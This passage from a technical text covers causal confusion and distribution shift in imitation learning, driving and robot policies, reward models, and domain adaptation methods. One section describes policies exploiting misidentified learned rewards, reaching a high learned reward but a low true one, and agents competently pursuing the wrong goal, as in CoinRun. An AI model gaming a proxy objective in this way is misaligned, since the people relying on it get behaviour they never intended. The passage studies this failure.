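The paper also cites results from driving in the video game GTA V. A policy given the car's past positions predicted the expert's held-out actions better than a policy without them. When driving, though, it covered 145 units of distance and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 269 units and 3.4 collisions for the other policy. The collision counts varied a lot, so the difference in distance is the better evidence.

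### Searching for the expert's causes

An engineer can remove a dashboard light by hand, but usually doesn't know which features are the problem. De Haan and colleagues search for them:

1. Represent each candidate graph by a list G of zeros and ones, where a one means that the corresponding feature is a cause of the expert's action. With n features there are 2ⁿ graphs.
2. Train a single network on the demonstrations, drawing G at random. The network receives G and the features that G keeps, with the others set to zero. It thereby learns a policy for every graph at once.
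3. Choose a graph by execution or by expert queries. In the first case, run the policies for whole episodes and fit a linear regression of the total reward on the entries of G, then favour graphs with a high predicted reward in the next episodes. In the second, ask the expert about states in which the policies disagree most, and favour graphs whose policies predict the answers.

For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which served as the features.

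Execution worked best. On MountainCar and Hopper, it took tens of episodes to find the correct causes and come close to the policies without the extra information. Another method, which compares the learner's runs with the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. On Pong and UpNDown, the search matched a policy that used the same compressed images but did not receive the previous action. On Enduro, it clearly improved on the confused policy.

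Expert queries also beat DAgger on MountainCar and Hopper for the same number of questions. DAgger needed hundreds of questions to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. But expert queries did not help on the Atari games.

The search depends on having features that separate causes from nuisances. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three features with a random rotation, the score fell from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes of execution, and from −140 to −165 with 20 expert queries. The car loses one point per step, so a score of −145 means it took roughly 145 steps to reach the top.

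Demonstrations alone could not identify the causes in MountainCar. The car's position and velocity cause the expert's action, but the previous state and action determine both. Given those, position and velocity carry almost no further information about the expert's action, so a standard discovery algorithm would wrongly rule them out as causes. This failure of faithfulness follows from the physics of the task, not from an unlikely coincidence.

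### Spencer and colleagues' objection

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the causal diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder of the current observation and the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues argue that the learner observes every relevant variable in those experiments, so nothing is confounded. They think the learner's actions cause covariate shift, and that the policy performs badly under it because it has too little data or the wrong form.

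They distinguish three regimes, according to whether the policy can represent the expert's behaviour and whether the expert visits the states that the learner will reach:

| Regime | Can the policy match the expert? | Does the expert cover the learner's states? | Bound on the extra cost of cloning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | yes | not required | close to zero with enough data | more data and a flexible model |
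| "Goldilocks" | no | yes, with density ratio at most C | the smaller of uTCε and T²ε | reweight the demonstrations, using a simulator |
| hard | no | no | T²ε | an interactive expert such as DAgger requires |

The density ratio is the importance weight from covariate shift, here the learner's probability of visiting a state divided by the expert's. The weights and the policy depend on each other, so the ALICE algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy in a simulator to estimate the ratio, reweights the recorded demonstrations and retrains the policy. With an exact ratio, the learner's performance gap with the expert grows in proportion to T, and no further expert queries are needed.

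The paper doesn't show ALICE improving on plain cloning, because plain cloning already did well on the standard benchmarks. Spencer and colleagues also gave the policy its previous action, which should have caused trouble if causal confusion were the main problem. The table shows average scores with 25 demonstrations (higher is better):

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with the previous action |
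|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

The extra information did not hurt performance on MountainCar, one of the tasks where de Haan and colleagues had found a large effect. Spencer and colleagues attribute such differences in results to stronger optimization and different networks. On Ant and Walker2d the scores fell, but by less than they varied between runs. These results show that good training can avoid the problem on simple tasks, but Spencer and colleagues consider the benchmarks too easy to represent real robotics.

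### Applying the stability test

The environment-node test shows when each side is right. If the expert acts only on what the learner observes, Xₜ blocks every path from S to Yₜ, including S → Aₜ₋₁ → Xₜ → Yₜ, so P(Yₜ | Xₜ) is stable, as Spencer and colleagues argue.

But a policy that uses only part of the observation may not be stable. If it uses the light alone, it conditions on an effect of the collider in S → Aₜ₋₁ ← hazard → Yₜ, which opens the path. The earlier numbers illustrate both cases:

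| What the policy uses | Probability that the expert would brake, expert driving | Same probability, copying policy driving | Share of steps, expert driving | Share of steps, copying policy driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light off | 0.025 | 0.20 | 80% | 100% |
| light off and hazard in view | 1 | 1 | 2% | 20% |

In the second row only the share of steps changes, which is covariate shift with an importance weight of 10. The right response is in the data, but it appears in so few steps that a policy can ignore it and still be 96 per cent accurate. If the demonstrations contained no hazards with the light off, even unlimited data of the same kind would not show whether the expert responds to the hazard or to the light.

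The causal diagnosis becomes necessary when the expert observes more than the learner. Suppose a parked van hides the pedestrian from the car's camera but not from the expert. The learner then observes only the light, and the first row of the table applies no matter how much data it has. The graph has the same form as in the lung cancer example, with the light in place of aspirin and the hidden pedestrian in place of smoking. Spencer and colleagues accept that an unobserved confounder would cause failure even with infinite data.

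DAgger would give an accurate error rate in this case, because the expert's new labels come from the states that the learner reaches. The policy would learn that the expert brakes in 20 per cent of the steps when the light is off. It still couldn't distinguish those steps from the others, so the engineer would need a better sensor or a more cautious rule.

Another option is to restrict the information the expert uses. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) did this in the driving simulator CARLA, where the expert is often a program with full access to the simulation. The usual program brakes for pedestrians that the learner's cameras can't see and relies on exact speeds that the learner can't measure. *LEAD* limited the program to road users and traffic lights within the cameras' view, and made it drive more cautiously in the dark, in rain and near visible hazards.

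With the same amount of data and the same network, the learner's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a long-route benchmark and from 83.6 to 84.9 on a short-route benchmark. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The expert's score didn't change, so the gain came from demonstrations that were easier to imitate. The experiment changed both what the expert saw and how cautiously it drove, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing hidden information.

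### Copycat policies

One image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so engineers often give a policy several recent observations. These can reveal hidden causes of the expert's action, but they also reveal the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls it the "copycat problem" when a policy then mostly repeats its previous action. Its remedy uses adversarial training to remove information about the previous action from the network's internal representation, using only recorded demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues point out that, in many of that paper's experiments, the same network without adversarial training already scored about as well as DAgger, which suggests that the network's design matters too.

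Repeating an action is sometimes correct. A driver who has begun to change lanes has a reason to continue, and in that case the previous action is a real cause of the next one.

In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) tested whether more data solves the problem. They built a simulated robot arm and scripted demonstrations with some of the irregularity of human ones. The simulator generated new demonstrations throughout training, so the training data was unlimited. Policies given the previous 24 states predicted the demonstrated actions better than policies given only the current one, but they could perform worse when they controlled the arm.

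This rules out overfitting to a small dataset. Park and Levine leave open whether the cause is copying or the larger range of unfamiliar inputs that a longer history allows. Unlimited data from the same script doesn't include the states that only a faulty policy reaches, so a lack of coverage remains a possible cause. The script also follows a plan that it draws in advance and that the learner can't see, so it is an expert with hidden information.

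Another of their experiments supports the coverage explanation. They rescaled some input features without changing the information in them. The training and validation errors were almost identical, but success at the task differed substantially. Policies that agree on the expert's states can therefore behave differently in other states.

Many robot policies now output a sequence of actions and carry it out before taking a new observation. In this simulator, policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did well on two tasks where policies that chose one action at a time almost completely failed. Acting on new observations less often gives errors fewer chances to feed back. This can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that chose one action at a time, each based on a randomly delayed observation, also did well, though not quite as well.

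A policy with memory doesn't necessarily use it correctly. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tested a two-armed robot in situations where the current observation was the same but the history called for different targets. The policy chose the target that fitted its history in 6 of 32 runs on one task and 8 of 32 on another. The operators labelled the outcomes themselves and knew what they were testing, but the scores are low enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion.

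### Large driving and robot models

In driving, the most commonly suspected shortcut is the car's own motion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites findings that a model can achieve competitive driving scores from the car's motion and navigation instructions alone. Speed is also a legitimate reason to brake, so removing it from the input isn't a good solution. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) instead adds a network branch that plans from the surroundings without the car's motion, and reports less reliance on the shortcut.

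Nguyen and colleagues found a different shortcut. Their learner received a target point on the route ahead and steered towards it even when another vehicle was in the way. Changing where the target point enters the network raised the score on long routes from 34.1 to 40.7, and supplying the previous, current and next target points raised it to 42.1. The car then strayed from its route more often, because steering straight for the target had also helped it recover from errors.

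Vision-language-action models are robot policies built on models pretrained on images and text. Their usual shortcut is to infer the task from the scene and ignore the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes models that succeed in familiar scenes but fail when the scene suggests one task and the instruction requests another. *CofactVLA* (2026) reduces this reliance on the scene by comparing the model's computation with and without the instruction, and reports that success on real robots in unfamiliar conditions rose by 52.3 percentage points.

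Both papers treat this as shortcut learning or causal confusion, but the correlation comes from how people collected the demonstrations, not from the robot's own actions. The demonstrations nearly always paired certain objects with certain tasks. The learner receives the instruction and the scene, so if the demonstrator used nothing else, P(Y | X) is stable. The missing data are then the rare pairings of objects and tasks, which engineers can collect without letting a faulty policy control the robot.

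### Confusion in learned rewards

Causal confusion can also affect reward models, which learn from people's choices between behaviours. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) find in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that irrelevant features, noisy choices and incomplete observations can all make the learned reward depend on the wrong things. A policy trained to maximize such a reward moves away from the behaviours that people compared, so it gets a high learned reward but a low true reward.

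The policy causes its own shift here too, and training encourages this by pushing the policy toward states where the learned reward is too high. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem "reward confusion" and relates it to agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so an agent may learn to run to the right instead of to collect the coin, and both goals produce the same behaviour until the coin is moved.

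## Choosing an adaptation method from the graph and the available data

Each correction in the earlier sections suits a particular change, and applying it to a different one can make a model worse. An engineer can use the causal graph to choose between them:

1. Draw the graph, including unrecorded variables that plausibly influence the label. If the input is an image or a text, ask whether editing it could have changed the label.
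2. Draw an arrow from the environment node S into every variable whose mechanism may differ in the target. If in doubt, draw the arrow.
3. Add the inclusion variable I, with arrows from whatever influenced which cases entered the training data.
4. Look for feature sets that d-separate the label from both S and I. A model trained on such a set needs no correction.
5. If no such set exists, or if the best one predicts poorly, list the data available from the target and choose a method from the table below.
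6. Compare the result with an ordinary model trained on all features. Use labelled target data if there are any, and otherwise a source environment held back from training.

In the graph smoking → disease → sign on the scan, a model that uses smoking and the sign needs no correction if S points only at smoking. If S also points at the disease, no feature set is stable, but unlabelled target data are enough to correct for the change in prevalence separately for smokers and non-smokers. If S points at the sign as well, the engineer needs confirmed diagnoses or separate measurements of the new scanner.

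The last column of the table gives an assumption that the data in the second column can't confirm.

| What may change | Available data | Method | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X) only (covariate shift) | nothing from the target | a flexible model on all features | P(Y \| X) is the same, and the source covers the target's inputs |
| P(X) only (covariate shift) | unlabelled target data | importance weights, if the model is too simple | P(Y \| X) is the same |
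| P(Y) only (label shift) | unlabelled target data | prior correction | P(X \| Y) is the same |
| P(X \| Y), with or without P(Y) | unlabelled target data | a location-scale or transport method | the change has the assumed form |
| mechanisms of known features | a graph, nothing from the target | a stable feature set or graph surgery | S has no other arrows |
| mechanisms of unknown features | several labelled source environments | a search for a stable set, or causal regularization | what is stable across the sources is stable in the target |
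| a hidden cause | unlabelled target data, and proxies in the source | reweighting the hidden cause | the proxies meet the independence conditions |
| the label's own mechanism | unlabelled target data, and several labelled source environments | inference from an effect of the label | the effect's mechanism is the same |
| the label's own mechanism | a few target labels | adjusting the source model | the change has a simple form |
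| who enters the dataset, by X or by Y | population data on X or Y | importance weights or prior correction | inclusion depends on nothing else |
| a spurious attribute | source data that record the attribute | an independence penalty | the correlation has the assumed origin |
| the model's own actions | an expert who can label new states | DAgger | the expert uses only what the model observes |
| several mechanisms, or unknown ones | a few target labels | a choice among candidate models | the labelled cases resemble future ones |

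### Testing which mechanisms changed

With some labelled target data, an engineer can test which arrows from S are needed. Schrouff and colleagues test each variable U in the graph separately. The null hypothesis is

P(U | parents of U, S = 0) = P(U | parents of U, S = 1),

where S is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. The test works as follows:

1. Split the source data and the target data into two parts each.
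2. On one part, calculate importance weights that give the parents of U the same distribution in both environments.
3. On the other part, compare the weighted averages of U. Repeat this on many random resamples to get a p-value.
4. If U has many dimensions, as an image does, compare a summary of it, such as the output of a model trained on the source.

Weighting distinguishes a direct change in a variable from one inherited from its causes. In an earlier example, the prevalence of the disease rose from 3.6 to 6 per cent because the share of smokers rose from 20 to 50 per cent. If we weight both populations so that half of each smokes, the prevalence is 6 per cent in both, so only smoking needs an arrow from S.

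Schrouff and colleagues first checked the test on data where they knew the answer. On random splits of a single dataset, it gave false alarms about 5 per cent of the time, as intended. When they removed some younger patients with a particular condition from the source, it correctly detected changes in both age and diagnosis.

They then used it to find out why two medical models became less fair in a new environment. The dermatology model chooses among 27 categories of skin condition. In the American data it was trained on, its accuracy differed by at most 1 percentage point between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 13 points. The tests found changes in all three parts of the graph:

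- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40.
- Three of the 27 categories had a different frequency even after weighting for age and sex.
- The images differed even among patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, older women with one common condition had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the United States.

Schrouff and colleagues call a change in several mechanisms a compound shift. Compound shifts often arise when one unrecorded factor affects several variables. For instance, a new device may produce different images and also be used on a different group of patients.

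The second model uses health records from the first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether a patient will stay longer than three days. The source was 17,641 patients in general units, and the target was 10,442 patients in cardiac units of the same hospital. The tests found changes in age, sex, five existing illnesses and treatments, but no significant change in the mechanisms of the laboratory results or the length of stay.

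The last result suggests that the model's P(Y | X) is stable. But the model wasn't given the reason for admission, which Schrouff and colleagues consider a main driver of all the variables, and a hidden cause like this would normally make P(Y | X) unstable. They warn that the tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that a mechanism is unchanged, because a test on a small sample may miss a real change.

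They also tried a standard repair, adjusting the health-record model's predictions on the source so that its error rates were equal across age groups. The largest accuracy gap between age groups fell from 7 to 0.8 percentage points in the general units but rose from about 7 to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

### What unlabelled data can rule out

Without target labels, an engineer can test for shift only in variables whose parents are all recorded features. Unlabelled data cannot rule out covariate shift, because any new P(X) is compatible with the old P(Y | X).

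Unlabelled target data can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the target's features must be a mixture of the features of ill and healthy source patients. In the yes-or-no scan example, the sign could then appear in 10 to 90 per cent of patients, so a frequency of 95 per cent would rule out label shift as the only change. Otherwise, as earlier examples showed, unlabelled data often can't be used to distinguish a new prevalence from a new scanner or a change in patients' anatomy, and a change in the label's own mechanism can leave them unchanged.

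### CausalShift: from diagnosis to method

*CausalShift* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes software that diagnoses a shift and chooses an adaptation method automatically. The software first grades the available causal knowledge: a full graph (level A), several environments (B), a single dataset (C), or a single dataset with too many features to search (D). It then checks for problems such as selection bias, tests which distributions have changed, and splits the drop in performance into a part due to the change in P(X) and a part due to the change in P(Y | X).

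If the P(X) part is large, the software recommends importance weights. If the P(Y | X) part is large, it recommends retraining or a search for stable features, and with a full graph it can use a counterfactual stable distribution. When the type of shift is unclear, it uses weighted conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. That guarantee requires covariate shift, where the source matches the target after importance weighting, so it may not hold when the type of shift is unclear.

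The experiments used logistic regression throughout. The table compares CausalShift with ordinary training, in per cent:

| Data | Target accuracy, ordinary | Target accuracy, CausalShift | Drop from source, ordinary | Drop from source, CausalShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simulated | 71.5 | 67.6 | 26.7 | 6.8 |
| coloured digits | 12.0 | 50.0 | 72.6 | 0.1 |
| tissue images from a new hospital | 79.9 | 80.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
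| census data from new states | 72.2 | 72.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The preprint's main measure is the drop in accuracy from source to target, but a model can have a small drop because it is inaccurate in both. On the simulated data, CausalShift was about 74 per cent accurate in the source, compared with 98 per cent for ordinary training, and it was also less accurate in the target. The coloured digits had two classes, so random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. The gain on tissue images is 6 of 1,000 test images.

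CausalShift reported concept shift for all three simulated shifts, even when it had the correct graph, so it misclassified the two that the preprint calls covariate shift and mixed shift. The benchmark's design partly explains these errors. The label causes the features in the simulation, and the "covariate shift" variant changes how strongly one feature follows the label. This is a conditional shift, and it changes P(Y | X). For the tissue images, the preprint attributes the drop mainly to P(X) in one place and entirely to P(Y | X) in another. These experiments don't show that the software can reliably connect a diagnosis to a method, although that is a sensible aim.

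### When a few target labels are enough

Even with a stable feature set, the engineer has to decide whether to use it, as the bike data showed. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask how many target labels it takes to decide. Their example has two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer:

Y := X₁ + X₂ + U_Y, X₃ := Y + U₃, X₄ := Y + U₄,

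where every noise term has variance 1. In the target, X₁, X₂ and the noise in X₃ each increase by t on average, while the mechanism of X₄ stays the same. The mean squared errors of models trained on a large source sample are:

| Features | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the causes and the stable symptom X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
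| all four features | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using all the features is best until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats using only the causes until about 2.4.

The researchers propose a way to choose when the size of the shift is unknown:

1. Train one linear model on the source for each candidate feature set.
2. On half of the labelled target data, train a model from scratch. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from it, and if none remain, use the new model.
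3. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average. Discard those too far from the average, and repeat until no more drop out.

Let Δ be the difference in target error between the best and second-best candidates, and M the number of candidates left after step 2. If the best candidate is close to optimal and the source sample is large, the method needs roughly log(M)/Δ target labels to match the best candidate, plus a minimum that grows with the number of features. Kostin and colleagues also prove that, with two candidates and far fewer than 1/Δ labels, no algorithm can reliably benefit from having them.

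In the example, the errors of the stable model and the model with all features differ by 0.06 at t = 1 and by 0.83 at t = 3. Choosing correctly therefore takes about 15 times as many labels at t = 1 as at t = 3, but a wrong choice at t = 1 adds little error. In simulations with only four target labels, the method did well under small and large shifts. Under medium shifts it did worse than the stable model, especially when there were more candidates. Using eight labels reduced this problem considerably.

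They also tested the method on sensor readings from the light tunnel described earlier, with three source environments of 10,000 examples each. The ordinary source model had the highest target error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the features that appear in every feature set that looks stable across the sources. The new method had a low error with few target labels. The target was an intervention that caused a strong shift, so the test favoured methods that adapt.

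In a second test, on gene activity in retinal cells, invariant causal prediction accepted no feature sets, probably because many genes were unmeasured, so the researchers had to use all 512 subsets of the nine predictors as candidates.

### Do causal features transfer better in practice?

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models trained on causal features with models trained on all features, using 16 tabular prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they used existing research to select features that almost certainly cause the label, and a larger set that arguably do. In all 16 tasks, models trained on all features were at least as accurate as those trained on either set, within the margin of error, both in the original environment and in a new one. In seven tasks, models that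 used only the almost certain causes did little more than predict the most common label. Adding effects of the label to the causes improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks where the researchers had identified such effects. Causal training methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguable causes, and causal discovery algorithms rarely found any causes. In one task, predicting whether students answer a question correctly, leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new environment, although that skill is clearly a cause.

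One reply is that these models did not meet the theory's conditions. A causal model is guaranteed to be stable only if it includes all the direct causes, and the strict selection for hospital mortality kept 5 of 7,491 features. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they may have left out causes and that hidden confounders may remain. They say their results don't contradict the theory but cast doubt on whether its assumptions hold for data like these. They also point out that if environments differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best classifier is the same in all of them. There is then no reason to discard features.

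The skin cancer example suggests another reply, that causes alone were the wrong comparison because the best stable set also includes effects whose mechanisms don't change. Even that set predicts less accurately than all features when shifts are small. Kostin and colleagues add that the available environments often aren't enough to identify which features are stable.

Later tests gave similar results to the original study. *When Shift Happens* (2025) simulated data with 50 features and varied the share that cause the label, to see whether ordinary models do well only because most features in tabular data are causes. Ordinary models again performed better. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), a model for intensive care was trained on patients aged 75 or younger and tested on older ones. The version that used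 only the causes it had identified was accurate, but the full version was more accurate.

These results are good evidence against discarding non-causal features by default. They are less informative about settings where a mechanism is known to change sharply, such as the admission policy for pneumonia patients with asthma. Nastl and Hardt name pneumonia mortality as a task where causal methods may help.

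### An unknown or wrong graph

Using a wrong graph can lead to a larger error than using no graph. If the engineer in the skin cancer example marks X₃ as the unstable symptom, but the measurement that changes is X₄, the supposedly stable model has an error of 0.5 + t²/4. At t = 3, this is 2.75, compared with 1.33 for the model that uses all features.

An engineer who is unsure about the graph can keep several plausible graphs. If there are no hidden confounders, each combination of a graph and a set of changing features gives one best stable set, which contains every feature except the effects of the label whose mechanisms change and anything downstream of those effects. Collecting these sets over all plausible graphs gives a list of candidates for the selection method of Kostin and colleagues. Uncertainty makes the list longer, but the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm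 of its length, so 512 candidates need about nine times as many labels as two. With hidden confounders, even a fully known graph with d features can produce up to 2^(d/4) candidates.

A few variables known with certainty to be causes do not necessarily form a stable set. In the example, if two source environments differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction returns X₁ alone. X₁ is a true cause, but a model that uses only X₁ fails when X₂ changes.

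### Several changes at once

Compound shifts often leave no stable feature set. Schrouff and colleagues found that selecting features to preserve fairness would have left the health-record model with no features. The changes may still be correctable one at a time if separate measurements are available for some of them. If a hospital has both a new scanner and a new mix of patients, scanning the same people on both machines shows how the scanner's sensitivity and false-positive rate have changed. The new prevalence can then be calculated from those rates and the share of patients with the sign. The scanner's error rates have to be updated first, because using the old ones would give the wrong prevalence.

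When no correction fits, Schrouff and colleagues recommend changes outside the algorithm. Developers can collect data early from the places where they expect to use the model, or choose a task in which errors do less harm, such as outlining a structure in an image instead of diagnosing a disease. They can also run the model alongside normal care without letting it influence decisions, and keep monitoring it after deployment.

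### Images and text

Image and text datasets usually don't include the variables in the causal graph. A pixel has no causal meaning of its own, so selecting stable pixels makes little sense. Masking the irrelevant parts of an image approximates selecting stable features, but it requires a mask for every training image, and the unmasked part can still contain unstable information.

Engineers can still draw the whole input as one node, but they then have to test for changed mechanisms using a summary of the input, such as a model's output, and these tests miss any change that doesn't affect the summary.

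Kostin and colleagues also tried their selection method on images, where they had no feature sets to use as candidates. They predicted the brightness of a light from photographs taken inside the tunnel, with changes to the camera settings. Their candidates were 21 simple models trained on the internal representations of a CLIP model, using three training methods on every combination of three source environments. When trained on all three environments together, the three methods gave nearly the same model, which had high error in the target. The selection method did nearly as well as the best candidate or a model trained only on the labelled target images, whichever was better. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on those images sometimes did worse than training on them alone.
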